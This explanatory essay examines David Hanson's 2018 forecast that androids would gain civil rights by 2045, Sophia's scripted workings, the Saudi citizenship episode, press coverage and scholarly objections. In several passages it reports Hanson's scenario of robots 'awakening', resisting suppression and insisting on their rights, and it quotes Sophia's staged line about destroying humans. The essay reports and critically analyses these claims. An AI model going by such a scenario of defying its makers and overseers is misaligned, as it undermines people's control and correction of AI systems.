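# David Hanson's forecast that androids would win civil rights by 2045

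## David Hanson, Sophia and the question of robot rights before 2018

In May 2018 the roboticist David Hanson, maker of the humanlike robot Sophia, forecast that androids would have civil rights by 2045. The Independent's *Robots will have civil rights by 2045* reported that these would include the rights to marry, own land and vote in general elections.

An android is a robot built to look and behave like a human being. Civil rights are the legal rights of a member of a political community, and citizenship is membership of a state. The World's *Saudi Arabia has a new citizen* (2017) gave owning property and voting as the typical rights of a citizen. Many countries give foreigners some civil rights but not others, letting them marry and buy land but not take part in national elections.

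Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights or duties in law, and it does not require a mind. A company is a legal person that can own a building, sign a contract, sue and pay damages, though nobody thinks it is conscious. It cannot marry or vote in a general election. A legislature could therefore make a robot a legal person for some narrow purpose without deciding whether the robot has experiences. A draft report in the European Parliament proposed something similar in 2017. According to DW's *Saudi Arabia grants robot citizenship* (2017), the proposed "personhood" for autonomous robots would have served to establish liability, without giving robots any of the rights of humans.

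Moral status is different again, because a being that has it is owed consideration for its own sake, whatever the law says. Most people think a dog has some moral status, although the law usually treats it as property, and that a company has none, although the law treats it as a person. Hanson's forecast was about law, but his reason for it was about minds. He expected robots to "awaken" and demand their rights.

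### From sculpture to Sophia

Hanson came to robotics from art. He told interviewer Catherine Jewell (2018) of the World Intellectual Property Organization that he built his first humanoid robot in the early 1990s, took a degree in film, animation and video, and worked as a sculptor before moving into robot development at Disney Imagineering, Disney's design arm.

Much of what outsiders know about Hanson's company comes from Thomas Riccio, a professor of performance at the University of Texas at Dallas. Riccio taught Hanson when Hanson was a doctoral student, wrote characters for his robots from 2005, and was the company's creative director from 2018 to early 2019. *Sophia Robot* (Riccio, 2021) describes Hanson as an artist and "anarchic showman" with no training in engineering or computer science, whose robots began as performances and had technology added to fit. Riccio plainly admires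 him, which makes the essay's unflattering details easier to believe.

Hanson made his name with a robot portrait of Philip K. Dick, the American science fiction writer whose novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* became the film *Blade Runner*. According to Hanson Robotics' *Philip K Dick*, the robot debuted at *Wired* magazine's NextFest in 2005, used software that drew on thousands of pages of Dick's journals, letters and published work, and won an award from AAAI, a scientific society for AI research. That December the head disappeared on a flight out of Dallas while Hanson was taking it to Google's headquarters, an episode that opens David Dufty's book *How to Build an Android*. Hanson Robotics built a replacement in 2011.

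The early robots conversed using lines that writers had stored in a spreadsheet. The software searched for the line that best matched the keywords it had picked up, and tags in the text triggered facial expressions. When the software couldn't interpret a question, the robot used a line Riccio had prepared to suit its character. The Einstein robot would apologise and explain that it had been thinking about black holes, while the Dick robot would demand to know whether the visitor was human. These lines made a failure to understand seem like a quirk of personality. The company later used the same technique with Sophia, whose stumbles it attributed to youth.

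Hanson also got his purpose from Dick, whose novel *VALIS* (1981) he read as a teenager. The title stands for "Vast Active Living Intelligence System", an alien intelligence that communicates with humanity from a satellite, and one of the characters is a two-year-old messiah called Sophia. Hanson took from the book the idea that a benevolent superintelligence is the destiny of the species. In his 2007 doctoral dissertation, which Riccio quotes, he wrote of himself in the third person that at 16 he had found his purpose, "to build the compassionate machine". The title of the 2018 paper behind the forecast, "Entering the Age of Living Intelligence Systems and Android Society", echoes Dick's phrase.

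Hanson thought machines without compassion would be dangerous. In 2013, he told an interviewer in Digital Trends' *Playing God* that most funded AI research was for military uses, where a conscience could get in the way, and that almost no money went to machines that understand people. He expected social robots to lead to machines with "consciousness and conscience at the same time". He also told Jewell that a humanlike body would let a machine learn as babies do and make it easier for people to feel empathy with it. He acknowledged in 2013 that none of this had happened yet, telling Digital Trends, "There's not really a mind in these machines, like a human mind."

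The other large influence on Hanson was the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil argues that technological change is exponential, so that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of its opening years. He expects machine intelligence to overtake human intelligence within a few decades, and change to become so fast that it breaks with all earlier history. He calls this the singularity and dates it to about 2045. Hanson believes in it, according to Riccio, and built the idea into his products. Zeno, a 24-inch boy robot from 2007 that never worked properly, came with the slogan "The Next Step in Human Evolution Isn't Human" and a story by Hanson and Riccio in which robots become sentient. Hanson was thus writing fiction about sentient robots more than a decade before he forecast them.

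The year 2045 also appeared in the name of the Global Future 2045 congress, which the Russian billionaire Dmitry Itskov founded to pursue immortality by moving human minds into machines. The political analyst Roland Benedikter notes in Cato Unbound's *Citizen Robot* that Hanson and Kurzweil were among those who used the congress's open letter of March 2013 to ask the UN Secretary-General for money and support for humanlike robots. Hanson was to unveil a remote-controlled android of Itskov at the congress in New York that June. He had taken the commission less than two months before he spoke to Digital Trends, and he missed the deadline, as Tobe (2013) reported in *World’s Most Human-Like Android Wasn’t Unveiled at GF2045*. Hanson therefore knew the date well, but it is uncertain whether he took his forecast's year from Kurzweil, from the congress or from neither. The Independent pointed out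 the match with Kurzweil without tracing one forecast to the other.

### How Sophia worked

Hanson moved his company to Hong Kong in 2014, and Sophia made its public debut at the South by Southwest festival in Austin, Texas, in March 2016. It became famous that month for a demonstration in which Hanson asked, "Do you want to destroy humans? Please say no," and it replied, "OK. I will destroy humans." Audrey Brown, a former DJ who was the company's main writer at the time, wrote such lines for the robot. According to Riccio, they "did what they were designed to do: draw media attention".

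Ben Goertzel, then chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, set out the robot's software in a blog post of June 2018. Goertzel listed three control systems, which the team switched between as the occasion required:

- **Scripted speech.** A "timeline editor" played back a prepared text. The team used it for speeches and for some interviews where the questions had come in beforehand.
- **Chatbot.** The software chose from a large stock of templated answers, using the context and a limited level of understanding. Now and then it took an answer from the internet or generated one partly at random.
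- **OpenCog.** This was experimental software that Goertzel's team meant as a step towards artificial general intelligence, a machine with the all-purpose intelligence of a person. It was still mostly a research project.

Goertzel wrote that most of the robot's public appearances used the script or the chatbot, and that OpenCog had become stable enough to control it in real time only in the months before his post.

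In chatbot mode, the robot recorded the visitor's voice and sent the audio to Google's servers, which returned lowercase text without punctuation. The dialogue software searched the text for keywords and picked a reply that a human had written. More than 30 small motors then moved the face to match the reply. If the reply was slow to arrive, programmed head and hand movements made the robot appear to be thinking. Brown told Riccio that the system usually failed on sentences with three or four clauses.

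In an interview that the World Economic Forum (2017) published, a journalist asked Sophia how it learned things, and it replied with an unrelated question, "What are your opinions on the Bitcoin bubble?" Quartz reported the same month that Sophia's chatbot drew on outside data such as cryptocurrency prices when it chose its replies, which may explain the answer.

At first the company scripted 90% of Sophia's events. Later it mixed scripts with chatbot replies, and Sophia could hold some entire conversations using only the chatbot. Hanson wrote the scripts for important AI events, alone or with staff, while one or two writers settled the lines for corporate events with the sponsor. An appearance of one to three days earned $30,000 to $50,000, and a commercial earned $200,000 to $350,000. Building a Sophia cost $200,000 to $250,000, so a single commercial could pay for a robot. Before the Covid-19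 pandemic, four or five Sophias were on tour at once. Riccio says the writers had to develop a character who stood for the coming singularity and also "keep the cash flowing", and admits that these two jobs often conflicted.

In March 2018, two months before the forecast, Hanson told Riccio in an online meeting that Sophia was "simultaneously real and a work of aspirational fiction". Hanson Robotics' own page about the robot, written in Sophia's voice, similarly describes it as partly a science fiction character and partly real science, but audiences could not easily tell which part they were watching.

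### The Saudi citizenship

On 25 October 2017 Sophia was on stage in Riyadh at the Future Investment Initiative, a conference hosted by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. The moderator, CNBC presenter Andrew Ross Sorkin, broke off to make "a little announcement" that Sophia had received the first Saudi citizenship for a robot. Sophia thanked the kingdom and called the moment historic. *Saudi Arabia First Country to Grant a Robot Citizenship* (2017), a press release reprinted by RoboticsTomorrow, also mentions Neom, a $500 billion business zone that the Saudis had announced the day before and that was to feature robotics heavily.

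The Ministry of Culture and Information confirmed the award but did not reply when DW asked what benefits came with it. In November the company was still waiting for formal documents and a discussion of what citizenship would mean for a robot, according to Quartz. The Saudis never defined the status, and Riccio concludes that it had no legal force, no international recognition and no value beyond publicity.

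A real grant of citizenship would have required answers to basic questions, including who the citizen was and whether somebody can own a citizen. A company spokesperson told Quartz that Sophia was a "holistic entity and concept", so a second identical robot would not have a separate identity, though citizenship does not work that way for anyone else. Benedikter raised the question of ownership in Cato Unbound in the spring of 2018, and also asked whether robot citizens should vote. Hanson Robotics carried on as before, and that September Hanson told Jewell that its business was renting, leasing and maintaining robots.

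Hanson has since said that he learned of the citizenship from the news, and that the Saudi government neither asked nor notified the company. He told an interviewer for Buddhistdoor Global's *The Potential of Personhood* that he took it as a useful provocation to think about respect for all beings. Riccio agrees that the award surprised the company. Staff wrote nearly all of the robot's lines at the time, and neither man explains how it had such a fitting thank-you ready.

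People objected at once, including Saudis. Social media users pointed out that the robot had no male guardian and wore no hijab, both of which the kingdom required of women. The World reported the case of a Saudi woman whose four-year-old had no citizenship because the father was Lebanese, and noted that foreign workers could not become citizens however long they stayed. The women who wrote for Sophia at Hanson Robotics objected strongly and lobbied the company to give the citizenship back, but the company kept it. Riccio attributes this to its hope for Saudi investment, as it always needed money. The writers did manage to add material on women's rights, racial equality and the environment to the chatbot.

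Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics researcher then at the University of Bath, told The Verge that the award was "obviously bullshit". She said, in remarks that Quartz repeated, that it was about "having a supposed equal you can turn on and off". The law scholar Ryan Calo disagreed with Benedikter about how open societies should respond, but accepted in Cato Unbound's *Much Ado about Robots* (2018) that pretending a puppet is a citizen is dangerous. The episode is nearly worthless as a precedent for robot rights, since no right came with it. But it put the words "robot" and "citizen" together in headlines around the world, and seven months later The Independent, reporting the forecast, cited it as one civil right that Sophia already had.

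### The dispute with Yann LeCun

The technical criticism of Sophia reached a wide public in January 2018. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, saw a video interview with the robot by Tech Insider, part of Business Insider. On 4 January he wrote on Twitter that it was to AI "as prestidigitation is to real magic". He suggested calling it "Potemkin AI" or "Wizard-of-Oz AI" and told Tech Insider that it was complicit in a scam, according to Business Insider's *Facebook's AI boss described Sophia the robot as 'complete b------t'*.

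Sophia's Twitter account answered that it was a bit hurt and still learning, according to GearBrain's *Sophia the robot is a scam and a 'bulls**t puppet'*. LeCun replied on Facebook that many people were "being deceived into thinking that this (mechanically sophisticated) animatronic puppet is intelligent". In the post, which The Daily Dot quoted, he wrote, "It's not hurt. It's a puppet," and said the robot had no feelings, no opinions and no understanding of its own words.

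Goertzel conceded nearly all of the technical point, telling Business Insider that he had never pretended Sophia was close to human-level intelligence. He added that nothing at Facebook or Google was close either, and he thought it outrageous to call one kind of narrow AI real and another fake. He attributed the hostility to jealousy over the attention Sophia received. He also said that telling people the robot understands nothing does not stop them wanting "to relate to her as a character", an observation that bears directly on robot rights.

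That is probably true, but it does not answer LeCun's complaint about what the public had been led to believe. Goertzel had explained the software openly more than once. On *The Tonight Show* in 2017, however, the host Jimmy Fallon asked Hanson whether Sophia was basically alive, and Hanson answered, "Oh yeah, she is basically alive." Riccio argues that Sophia is a work of art and that critics hold it to the wrong standard. That is a reasonable defence of a stage character, but nobody on the show told the audience that Sophia was one.

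In May 2018, the month of the forecast, Greshko (2018) reported in *Meet Sophia, the Robot That Looks Almost Human*, an article for *National Geographic*, that Sophia still followed prewritten trees of responses when talking with journalists and gave speeches the way the mechanical Abraham Lincoln does at Disney World.

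## The 2018 paper and how newspapers reported it

No public copy of Hanson's paper, "Entering the Age of Living Intelligence Systems and Android Society", has turned up, so readers have to rely on journalists for its contents. Three press reports together quote six full sentences and a few shorter phrases. The Independent gave the title and most of the quotations. Christian Today's *Sophia robot creator predicts humans will be marrying androids by 2045*, which drew on the Daily Mail and The Independent, had the fullest set of dates. Sputnik International, a Russian state news agency, took the story from The Sun and published *Humans to Start Getting Hitched With Robots in Just a Few Decades* on 4 June 2018.

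### The dated steps

| Year | What Hanson expected | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | AI matches the general intelligence of a one-year-old human | The Independent, Christian Today |
| 2031 | AI is able to join the military and the emergency services | Christian Today |
| 2035 | Androids surpass nearly everything that humans can do | Christian Today, Sputnik International |
| 2038 | A "Global Robotic Civil Rights Movement" begins | Christian Today, Sputnik International |
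| 2045 | Androids have civil rights | all three |

On this schedule, AI would advance from the level of an infant to beyond almost all human ability in six years, and androids would gain civil rights ten years later. Hanson evidently expected the law to change much more slowly than AI advanced.

Christian Today gave the most detail about the last step. By 2045 the Western world would start to acknowledge the movement and recognise robots as living entities, and the United States would be the first country to grant androids full civil rights. People would still treat them as second-class citizens for a time. This seems to conflict with "full" rights, unless Hanson meant that prejudice would outlast the change in the law.

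In the quoted sentences, Hanson predicts that lawmakers and corporations would first attempt "legal and ethical suppression of machine emotional maturity" so that people could feel safe. AI would still advance because people would keep demanding more capable machines, until robots reached a tipping point and began to "awaken and insist on their rights". Humans would then have to decide whether to accept "a greater, more inclusive vision of what it means to be human". In Christian Today's account, some of the androids start the movement themselves by questioning how people treat robots.

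### The link with *Detroit: Become Human*

The Independent reported that the paper came out ahead of the release of the video game *Detroit: Become Human*, and that it "marks the launch" of the game.

The French studio Quantic Dream developed the game, and Sony published it for the PlayStation 4 on 25 May 2018. The player controls three androids in a Detroit where android labour has restored prosperity. The androids serve humans until some of them become self-aware, and the player's choices decide what happens to them and to the city. The game has sold more than 15 million copies, according to Quantic Dream's *Detroit* (2026). Many more people have therefore probably come across the idea of android civil rights in the game than in Hanson's writing.

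The game's designers borrowed heavily from American history. The robotics researcher Christoph Bartneck, in *Visions of our android future*, pointed out that androids in the game have to board buses at the rear and stand in a compartment behind a glass wall. Some critics disliked this. The A.V. Club's *Detroit, Westworld, and moving androids beyond human* called the comparisons with real persecution tone-deaf. The reviewer also thought the game's central point was obvious: an android with a sophisticated sense of itself and the world deserves the same rights as any human. The point is easy to grant in a story because the writer can decide that the androids have such a sense, whereas Hanson had to predict that real ones would.

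Sony's launch campaign mixed fiction with events that looked like research. PlayStation Blog's *Watch 3 new short films that set the scene for PS4 exclusive* (2018) introduced a film about an android called Chloe with the question of whether an android can have a soul. In Australia the company ran what it called a social experiment, described in PlayStation Australia's *Everyday Australians React to the Introduction of Android Helpers in Daily Life* (2018). An actor in prosthetics posed as an android in public, walking a dog and ordering a coffee, while a camera recorded people's reactions. PlayStation Australia reported overwhelming mistrust but gave no count of the reactions. It had also advertised on Airtasker, a website for odd jobs, for help testing an android, and most of the more than 250 applications it received were positive, but the press release led with the mistrust.

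Sony also brought in academics for the launch. Bob Fisher of the University of Edinburgh joined a panel discussion on the future of AI, according to the university's *Sony Playstation game launch*.

A paper by the maker of the world's most famous robot would have suited this campaign well, but none of the three press reports names anyone who commissioned or paid for it. Sony may have asked Hanson for the paper, or he may have written it on his own initiative and let Sony use it. His company already hired Sophia out for commercials, so a commission is plausible but unproven.

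The best evidence in the paper of a connection to the game *Detroit* is that Hanson's android rights movement begins in 2038, the year the game's androids start to rebel. Sony's PlayStation page for the game and the Australian press release both give 2038, though another version of the PlayStation page gives 2036. Since 2038 is not a round number, the match is probably not a coincidence. If Hanson chose the year to fit the game, it is not evidence of when he really expected such a movement.

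The other similarities are weaker evidence, because the game and the paper shared an influence. GamesBeat's *David Cage interview* reports that Cage, the game's director, did a lot of research that stemmed from Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and tried to make the scenario as plausible as he could. Hanson had also been telling stories for years in which the authorities hold machines back and the machines want to be free, so he didn't need to get that plot from Sony's game. In the Zeno story, the government sets up an academy to study, educate and control new technology. In 2006 Riccio had written a monologue for another Hanson robot, Jules, in which the robot said it thought about "having a little freedom, getting out of the lab".

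### From "will require" to "will have"

The newspapers made the forecast sound firmer than the quoted sentences do. The Independent's headline and opening were also firmer than the body of its article. It wrote in the headline that robots "will have" civil rights, and in the opening that androids "will be given civil rights within 30 years". In the body it wrote that computers "will require the same rights as humans by 2045", which could mean that they will need rights or demand them, but not that they will get them.

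Christian Today's account, in which the United States grants androids full rights by 2045, supports the headline's stronger wording for that country. It gives much less support for the rest of the West, where other countries would only be starting to acknowledge the movement. In the words that definitely come from Hanson, robots "insist on" their rights, and he doesn't say there whether anyone agrees. The difference between demanding rights and being granted them matters a great deal for judging the forecast, because a programmer can already make a robot demand the vote, but giving it the vote would require a change in the law.

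Even the origin of the famous list of rights is uncertain. The Independent wrote in its own voice that robots would have "the right to marry, own land and vote in general elections". Sputnik International introduced almost the same words with "may include" and put them in quotation marks, but didn't make clear whether it was quoting Hanson or The Sun. The match suggests that The Independent and The Sun worked from the same text, perhaps the paper or a press release, or that one copied the other. Hanson may have written the list himself, but the reports don't establish that.

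Two of the three reports led with marriage. The Independent had mentioned only a right to marry, which two androids could exercise with each other. Christian Today's headline described humans marrying androids, and Sputnik International told readers that sex robots could soon become someone's wife or husband, though the quoted sentences don't mention sex robots.

The press had already covered a similar prediction. In December 2016, Fortune (2016) reported David Levy's prediction that marriages between humans and robots would be legal by 2050. Levy, who had written a book on love between humans and robots, was speaking at a London conference called "Love and Sex with Robots". Adrian Cheok, a professor at City University London, supported him by pointing out that some American states had banned marriage between black and white people within living memory. Hanson's forecast let newspapers run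 the marriage story again, with an earlier date and photographs of a celebrity robot.

All three reports called the text a "research paper". Most readers would take that to mean a peer-reviewed study with evidence, but none of the reports names a journal, a method or any data. Three of the six quoted sentences have "we" as their subject and tell readers what they must face or ought to do. In the last of these, Hanson urges people to use every available tool to "consider and steer the outcomes" towards the benefit of humanity. This style suits an essay or a manifesto, but calling the text a "research paper" gave the dates an authority that nothing in the reports justifies.

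The Independent at least told its readers about the game, in the third paragraph of its article. Christian Today and Sputnik International left it out, so their readers weren't told that the forecast had arrived alongside a product launch. Christian Today can't blame the Daily Mail for the omission, because it cited The Independent's article.

None of the three quoted an outside expert, although critics were easy to find. LeCun, for example, had publicly called Sophia a puppet four months earlier. The Independent set Kurzweil's date for the singularity beside Hanson's, which may have looked to readers like a second opinion. But Hanson was a follower of Kurzweil, so Kurzweil's date was weak support for his.

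The games website GamesRadar examined a game's fictional future more carefully than the newspapers examined Hanson's forecast. For *How realistic is Detroit*, its writer asked experts about that future, which includes a 37.3% unemployment rate in a city full of android workers. One expert expected new jobs in building, programming and testing the robots and in managing their data.

Later writers repeated the forecast in its strongest form. BroBible's *Humans One Day Soon Will Emotionally Bond, Fall In Love*, an article about a Polish philosopher's book on intimacy with robots, cited Hanson as predicting that androids "will be given civil rights" by 2045. The article's author added that it wouldn't even take that long. The article also mentioned the robot Sophia's 2016 line about destroying humans, as The Independent and Christian Today had done.

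### Forecast and "aspirational fiction"

Hanson had given a fair description of this kind of writing two months before the paper appeared. In the March 2018 meeting where he called Sophia both real and "a work of aspirational fiction", he told Riccio that the company could not "deliver the truth" if it made the robot only about what robots could do today, because "through fiction comes greater truth". He proposed combining existing technology with a character that carried forward "a speculative fiction for AI", and said the company had to set goals for what a robot like Sophia should represent in the future. That year, Riccio wrote lines to match, in which Sophia reported feeling "a little bit more every day how to be alive".

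Hanson's description of the robot also suits the paper, which combined a working roboticist's opinions about AI with a story in which machines become conscious and win their freedom. It ended by appealing to readers to help shape what happened. Hanson wanted the future he was predicting, and Riccio writes that he "calls for dreaming and willing the future into existence". He may have believed every date in the paper, but he had a reason to publish the dates even if he thought them optimistic. Newspaper readers who saw them reported as the findings of a research paper could not have known that.

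## Hanson's argument and the objections to it

Hanson's wish for this future doesn't make his reasoning wrong. The sentences quoted by The Independent and Christian Today, together with Christian Today's account of the final stage, contain an argument in five steps:

1. People keep demanding more generally intelligent machines, so developers build more complex ones.
2. At some level of complexity, robots awaken.
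3. The awakened robots insist on their rights.
4. Lawmakers and companies try to hold back the robots' emotional development, and fail.
5. Western societies, led by the United States, grant androids full civil rights.

Hanson gave few reasons in the quoted sentences, but he gave more in his interview with Jewell, four months after the forecast, and in a later interview with Buddhistdoor Global.

The claim about demand is the safest. People do want more capable machines, and companies expect to make money by building them. But customers can want intelligent machines without wanting androids. Software that reads contracts, for example, doesn't need a face. Hanson expects a humanlike body to help a machine learn, and he told Jewell that humans are the best example of general intelligence we know of. Those are reasons for a researcher to build androids, but customers may not pay for a body if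 a computer without one can do the work.

### Intelligence and consciousness

Hanson's argument depends mostly on the awakening. He based this part on emergence, in which a whole system shows patterns that its parts do not show separately. He told Jewell that new patterns emerge when "the conditions of a system are just right", and he saw evidence of this in the human nervous system and in some deep learning networks, the layered software behind much of modern AI. He thought that "true deep intelligence" would probably require such conditions.

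Emergence is too general an idea to support the forecast. Traffic jams also emerge from simpler parts, and nobody thinks they are conscious. Hanson would need a reason to expect consciousness in particular to emerge, and to do so at a level of complexity that engineers will reach before 2045. He also gave no argument for moving from intelligence to feeling. He defined superintelligence for Jewell as a greater than human capacity to create, solve problems and understand the world. A machine might have that capacity without feeling anything, but soon afterwards he invited readers to imagine what "sentient machines" could achieve.

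Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could be conscious. In *Debate: what is personhood in the age of AI?*, David Gunkel approaches the question from philosophy and law, and Jordan Wales from theology and psychology. Wales describes the philosopher David Chalmers's view that consciousness depends on how a system processes information rather than on what it is made of. On this view, a computer could be conscious, but only if its internal causes and effects had the same form as those that process information in a brain. This view suits Hanson well, but it still implies that complexity alone is not enough. Wales expects AIs built with present techniques to be "apparent but unreal persons", whose behaviour suggests an inner life that they do not have.

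In *Robot Rights?*, Birhane and van Dijk (2020) reject the idea that a human being is a complicated machine. They argue that people perceive and think as living bodies among other people, and that machines are tools that people use in that life. Hanson partly agrees, since he too thinks a mind needs a body and something like a childhood, but he believes engineers can give a machine both.

Even philosophers who favour rights for machines require more than intelligence. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues for the rights of machines that resemble people in their capacity for joy and suffering as well as reasoning.

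Hanson later became less certain. In 2018 he wrote that "there will come a tipping point". He told Buddhistdoor Global about genuinely compassionate and conscious AI: "We do not know when or even whether we can achieve this." This is a large concession, because everything in his forecast after the awakening depends on achieving such AI.

### What a robot's demand would prove

If robots began to demand rights, people would need to know where the demand came from, since a person may have written it. Riccio wrote a scene for a graduation ceremony at the Rhode Island School of Design in which Sophia asked the school's president when it could start as a student and offered to ask Hanson for "a little time off to attend classes". Riccio had rehearsed the exchange with the robot and the president.

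An AI that learns from human writing raises the same problem even without a script, because people have been writing demands for freedom for thousands of years. Hanson himself told Buddhistdoor Global that advanced AIs "are trained on human data and echo human experiences".

Defiance could even make robots more appealing to buyers. David Levy, who forecast marriages between humans and robots, said in an interview with Choi in *Humans Marrying Robots?* that most people might want a robot that sometimes refused a request, and that a programmer could set "the level of disagreement you want".

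The philosopher John Danaher argues that we judge other people's feelings by how they act, so we should apply the same standard to a robot that acts the same way. Wales replies with the example of a planetarium. A visitor who doesn't know where she is may reasonably believe she is looking at the night sky, but she is wrong, and learning about the planetarium gives her a reason to change her mind. Anyone who knows that Riccio wrote Sophia's lines is like the visitor who has learned where she is. The reply works less well for a robot whose makers cannot explain what it does, which is closer to the kind of robot Hanson had in mind.

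A conscious robot might also not want the vote. What it wanted would depend heavily on how people designed and trained it, and Hanson told Jewell that designers have to "wire the system" to value the long-term survival of humans and other life. A robot built that way might care a great deal about people without wanting to own land. Hanson doesn't explain why designers who could give a robot those values couldn't also make it content with its position.

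Designers can also choose not to build machines with wants of their own. Joanna Bryson, the AI ethicist who dismissed Sophia's citizenship, published *Robots should be slaves* in 2010. As Birhane and van Dijk summarise the paper, she argued that human well-being should be the prime concern and that worries about robots should never distract from it.

### Suppression and refusal

Hanson expected suppression to fail because AI "won't hold still". Competition does make it hard to stop AI from becoming more capable. But customers who want intelligence don't necessarily want emotions, so a company could make its robots more intelligent without giving them emotions. It would also have a motive to do so, because it can rent out a robot it owns, as Hanson's company does, but not one with a right to live free.

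If suppression failed, legislatures would still have to grant the rights, and they could refuse. Robots without votes would depend on humans to share power with them. This is possible, since parliaments elected by men did eventually give women the vote, but women already belonged to the same families and societies as the men who voted.

The European proposal for robot "personhood" provides a small test of Hanson's forecast. On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution with recommendations to the European Commission, which proposes EU laws. The resolution suggested making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause", a passage that the Catholic bishops' organisation COMECE quoted with concern. The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*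 explained that this would shift responsibility from the owner or manufacturer to the robot.

Even this limited status provoked opposition. According to RENFORCE Blog (2018), Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, wrote an open letter asking the Commission not to create it. TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018) reported that the letter was dated 5 April 2018 and had 156 signatories, a number that later passed 250.

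Cuddy (2018) reported in *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* that the signatories called the status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" and warned that it could breach human rights law. They thought "science fiction and a few recent sensational press announcements" had distorted Parliament's view of robots. UP' Magazine quoted their argument that a legal person, such as a company, has human beings behind it to represent and direct it. This is a good objection to making any robot of 2018 a legal person, but it would not apply to Hanson's awakened robots, which could represent themselves.

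*Refusing to award legal personality to AI*, a Vrije Universiteit Brussel blog post that disagrees with the decision, reports that Parliament later changed its position, expressly rejecting legal personality for AI and preferring to amend existing laws, such as those on liability. The status it rejected was far weaker than the one Hanson predicted, though other legislatures may decide differently by 2045.

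### The scholarly dispute

Academics were meanwhile arguing about whether robots could have rights, but none of the arguments discussed here was a reply to Hanson. The open letter predates his forecast, and neither Birhane and van Dijk's 2020 paper nor Gunkel's essay of the same year mentions it.

Birhane and van Dijk deny that robots are the kind of thing that can have rights or lack them. They compare a mistreated robot to the actor in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, who pretended to be in pain while volunteers believed they were hurting him. The experience traumatised some volunteers, but the actor came to no harm. They argue that cruelty to robots might likewise damage the cruel person or society without wronging the robot. The comparison holds only if the robot feels nothing, which a believer in the awakening would dispute.

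Birhane and van Dijk also argue that debating robot rights diverts attention from people machines already harm. In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user, described being trapped in the road when a delivery robot blocked her way onto the pavement. They write that asking whether the robot had a right to be there is "like protecting the gun instead of the victim". They show convincingly that AI systems harm people, but offer little evidence that arguments about robot rights make the harm worse.

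Their objection to comparing robots with oppressed people is stronger. They argue that listing robots with slaves and women dehumanises the people rather than humanising the robots. Hanson invited this objection when he called his predicted uprising a "Global Robotic Civil Rights Movement".

Their legal argument bears more directly on voting. In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) argue that robot rights would resemble corporate rights more than human rights. They believe corporate rights have weakened workers, consumers and voters by giving capital too much influence over politics and law. They call robot rights a "smoke screen" that could protect the AI industry from legal accountability. The European proposal illustrates this concern, since it would have moved liability from manufacturers to their machines.

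In *2020: The Year of Robot Rights*, Gunkel defends asking whether any robot should have rights, though he says he can't answer the question. He complains that people take "robot rights" to mean all human rights. Two French lawyers, for example, have proposed a right to privacy for home devices such as Alexa, to protect the family's data. A legislature could grant that right without granting others, such as the right to vote.

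The law already divides rights this way, and not only for companies. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) also cites New Zealand's Whanganui River, which is a legal person, and children, who have many rights but cannot vote. Gunkel's defence of robot rights therefore counts against Hanson's forecast, because if lawmakers can give robots one useful right at a time, they have less reason to grant the whole set.

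Gunkel also describes two theories of who can hold a right. The will theory requires the holder to be able to claim the right on its own behalf. The interest theory allows the law to extend rights to beings that cannot demand them. Hanson's robots insist on their rights, which seems to suit the will theory, but reciting a line is not the same as making a claim. Under the interest theory, a robot would still need interests for the law to protect.

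### Infants, pets and a wager

In the later interview, with Buddhistdoor Global, Hanson made a moral case for robots. He said that infants lack the mental and emotional depth of adults, but we rightly treat them as persons because they have the potential to develop it. He wanted people to take AIs seriously as potential beings too.

Potential can't be the whole explanation, because we also treat adults with severe cognitive disabilities as persons, as the same article acknowledges. Wales, following the philosopher Robert Spaemann, argues that an individual is a person because it belongs to a kind whose mature members ordinarily have the relevant capacities. Infants and disabled adults belong to such a kind, but robots do not, at least until some robots have those capacities. Infants also ordinarily develop without any new invention, whereas nobody knows how to make Sophia conscious. And since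 infants cannot vote, the comparison would at most justify protecting robots, not letting them vote.

Hanson also mentioned pets, whose feelings we infer from signs such as whimpering and tail wagging. Biology supports this inference for pets but not for a robot built to wag its tail, because the robot lacks the neurological structures that generate consciousness. Wales cites the 2012 Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness, according to which mammals, birds and some other animals have these structures.

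Buddhistdoor Global compared Hanson's last argument to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safer bet because a believer who is wrong loses little. Hanson thought we should assume that AI can become conscious and prepare to teach it compassion. "We have nothing to lose," he said. Humans would lose almost nothing by being courteous to AI, but they would lose more by giving it legal rights that reduced their own political power or compensation. According to Wales, Bryson has worried that even treating robots as persons could leave people with less to give each other. Even if Hanson's argument justifies acting as if machines will become conscious, it isn't evidence that they will.

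### Two illustrations

Someone could find each of the five steps likely and still have good reason to think the conclusion unlikely. If each step has a 70% chance of happening in time for 2045, provided that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The 70% is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. At 90% per step the chance is 59%, and at 50% it is 3%.

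A government might also grant androids rights by another route, either for publicity or because its citizens had become fond of their robots. If there were a 10% chance of this whenever the five steps failed, the total probability would rise from 17% to about 25%.

Voting, the other illustration, is harder to extend to robots than marriage or land ownership because a company can copy a robot. If every copy had a vote and cost $200,000 to $250,000, the range Riccio gave as the price of a Sophia, a rich buyer could add 100,000 voters for $20 billion to $25 billion. Adding 500, which might decide a very close race, would cost $100 million to $125 million. Mass production would lower the price, and if the law gave votes to software without a body, extra voters would cost almost nothing.

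Whoever controlled the androids' software could control their votes. Freeing the androids from their owners would not entirely solve this problem, since identical copies might well vote alike. A legislature could limit the number of copies or make them share one vote, but then androids would not have the same civil rights as humans.

### Marriage

Human attachment might be enough to make marriage between humans and robots legal, even without an awakening. Levy, who expected it by about 2050, told Choi that people would fall in love with "a convincing simulation of a human being". He thought robots could simulate love, and added, "but even if they can't, so what?" Adrian Cheok, who supported Levy's forecast, told Quartz that if a robot seems to love you and you feel that it does, the experience will be close to human love.

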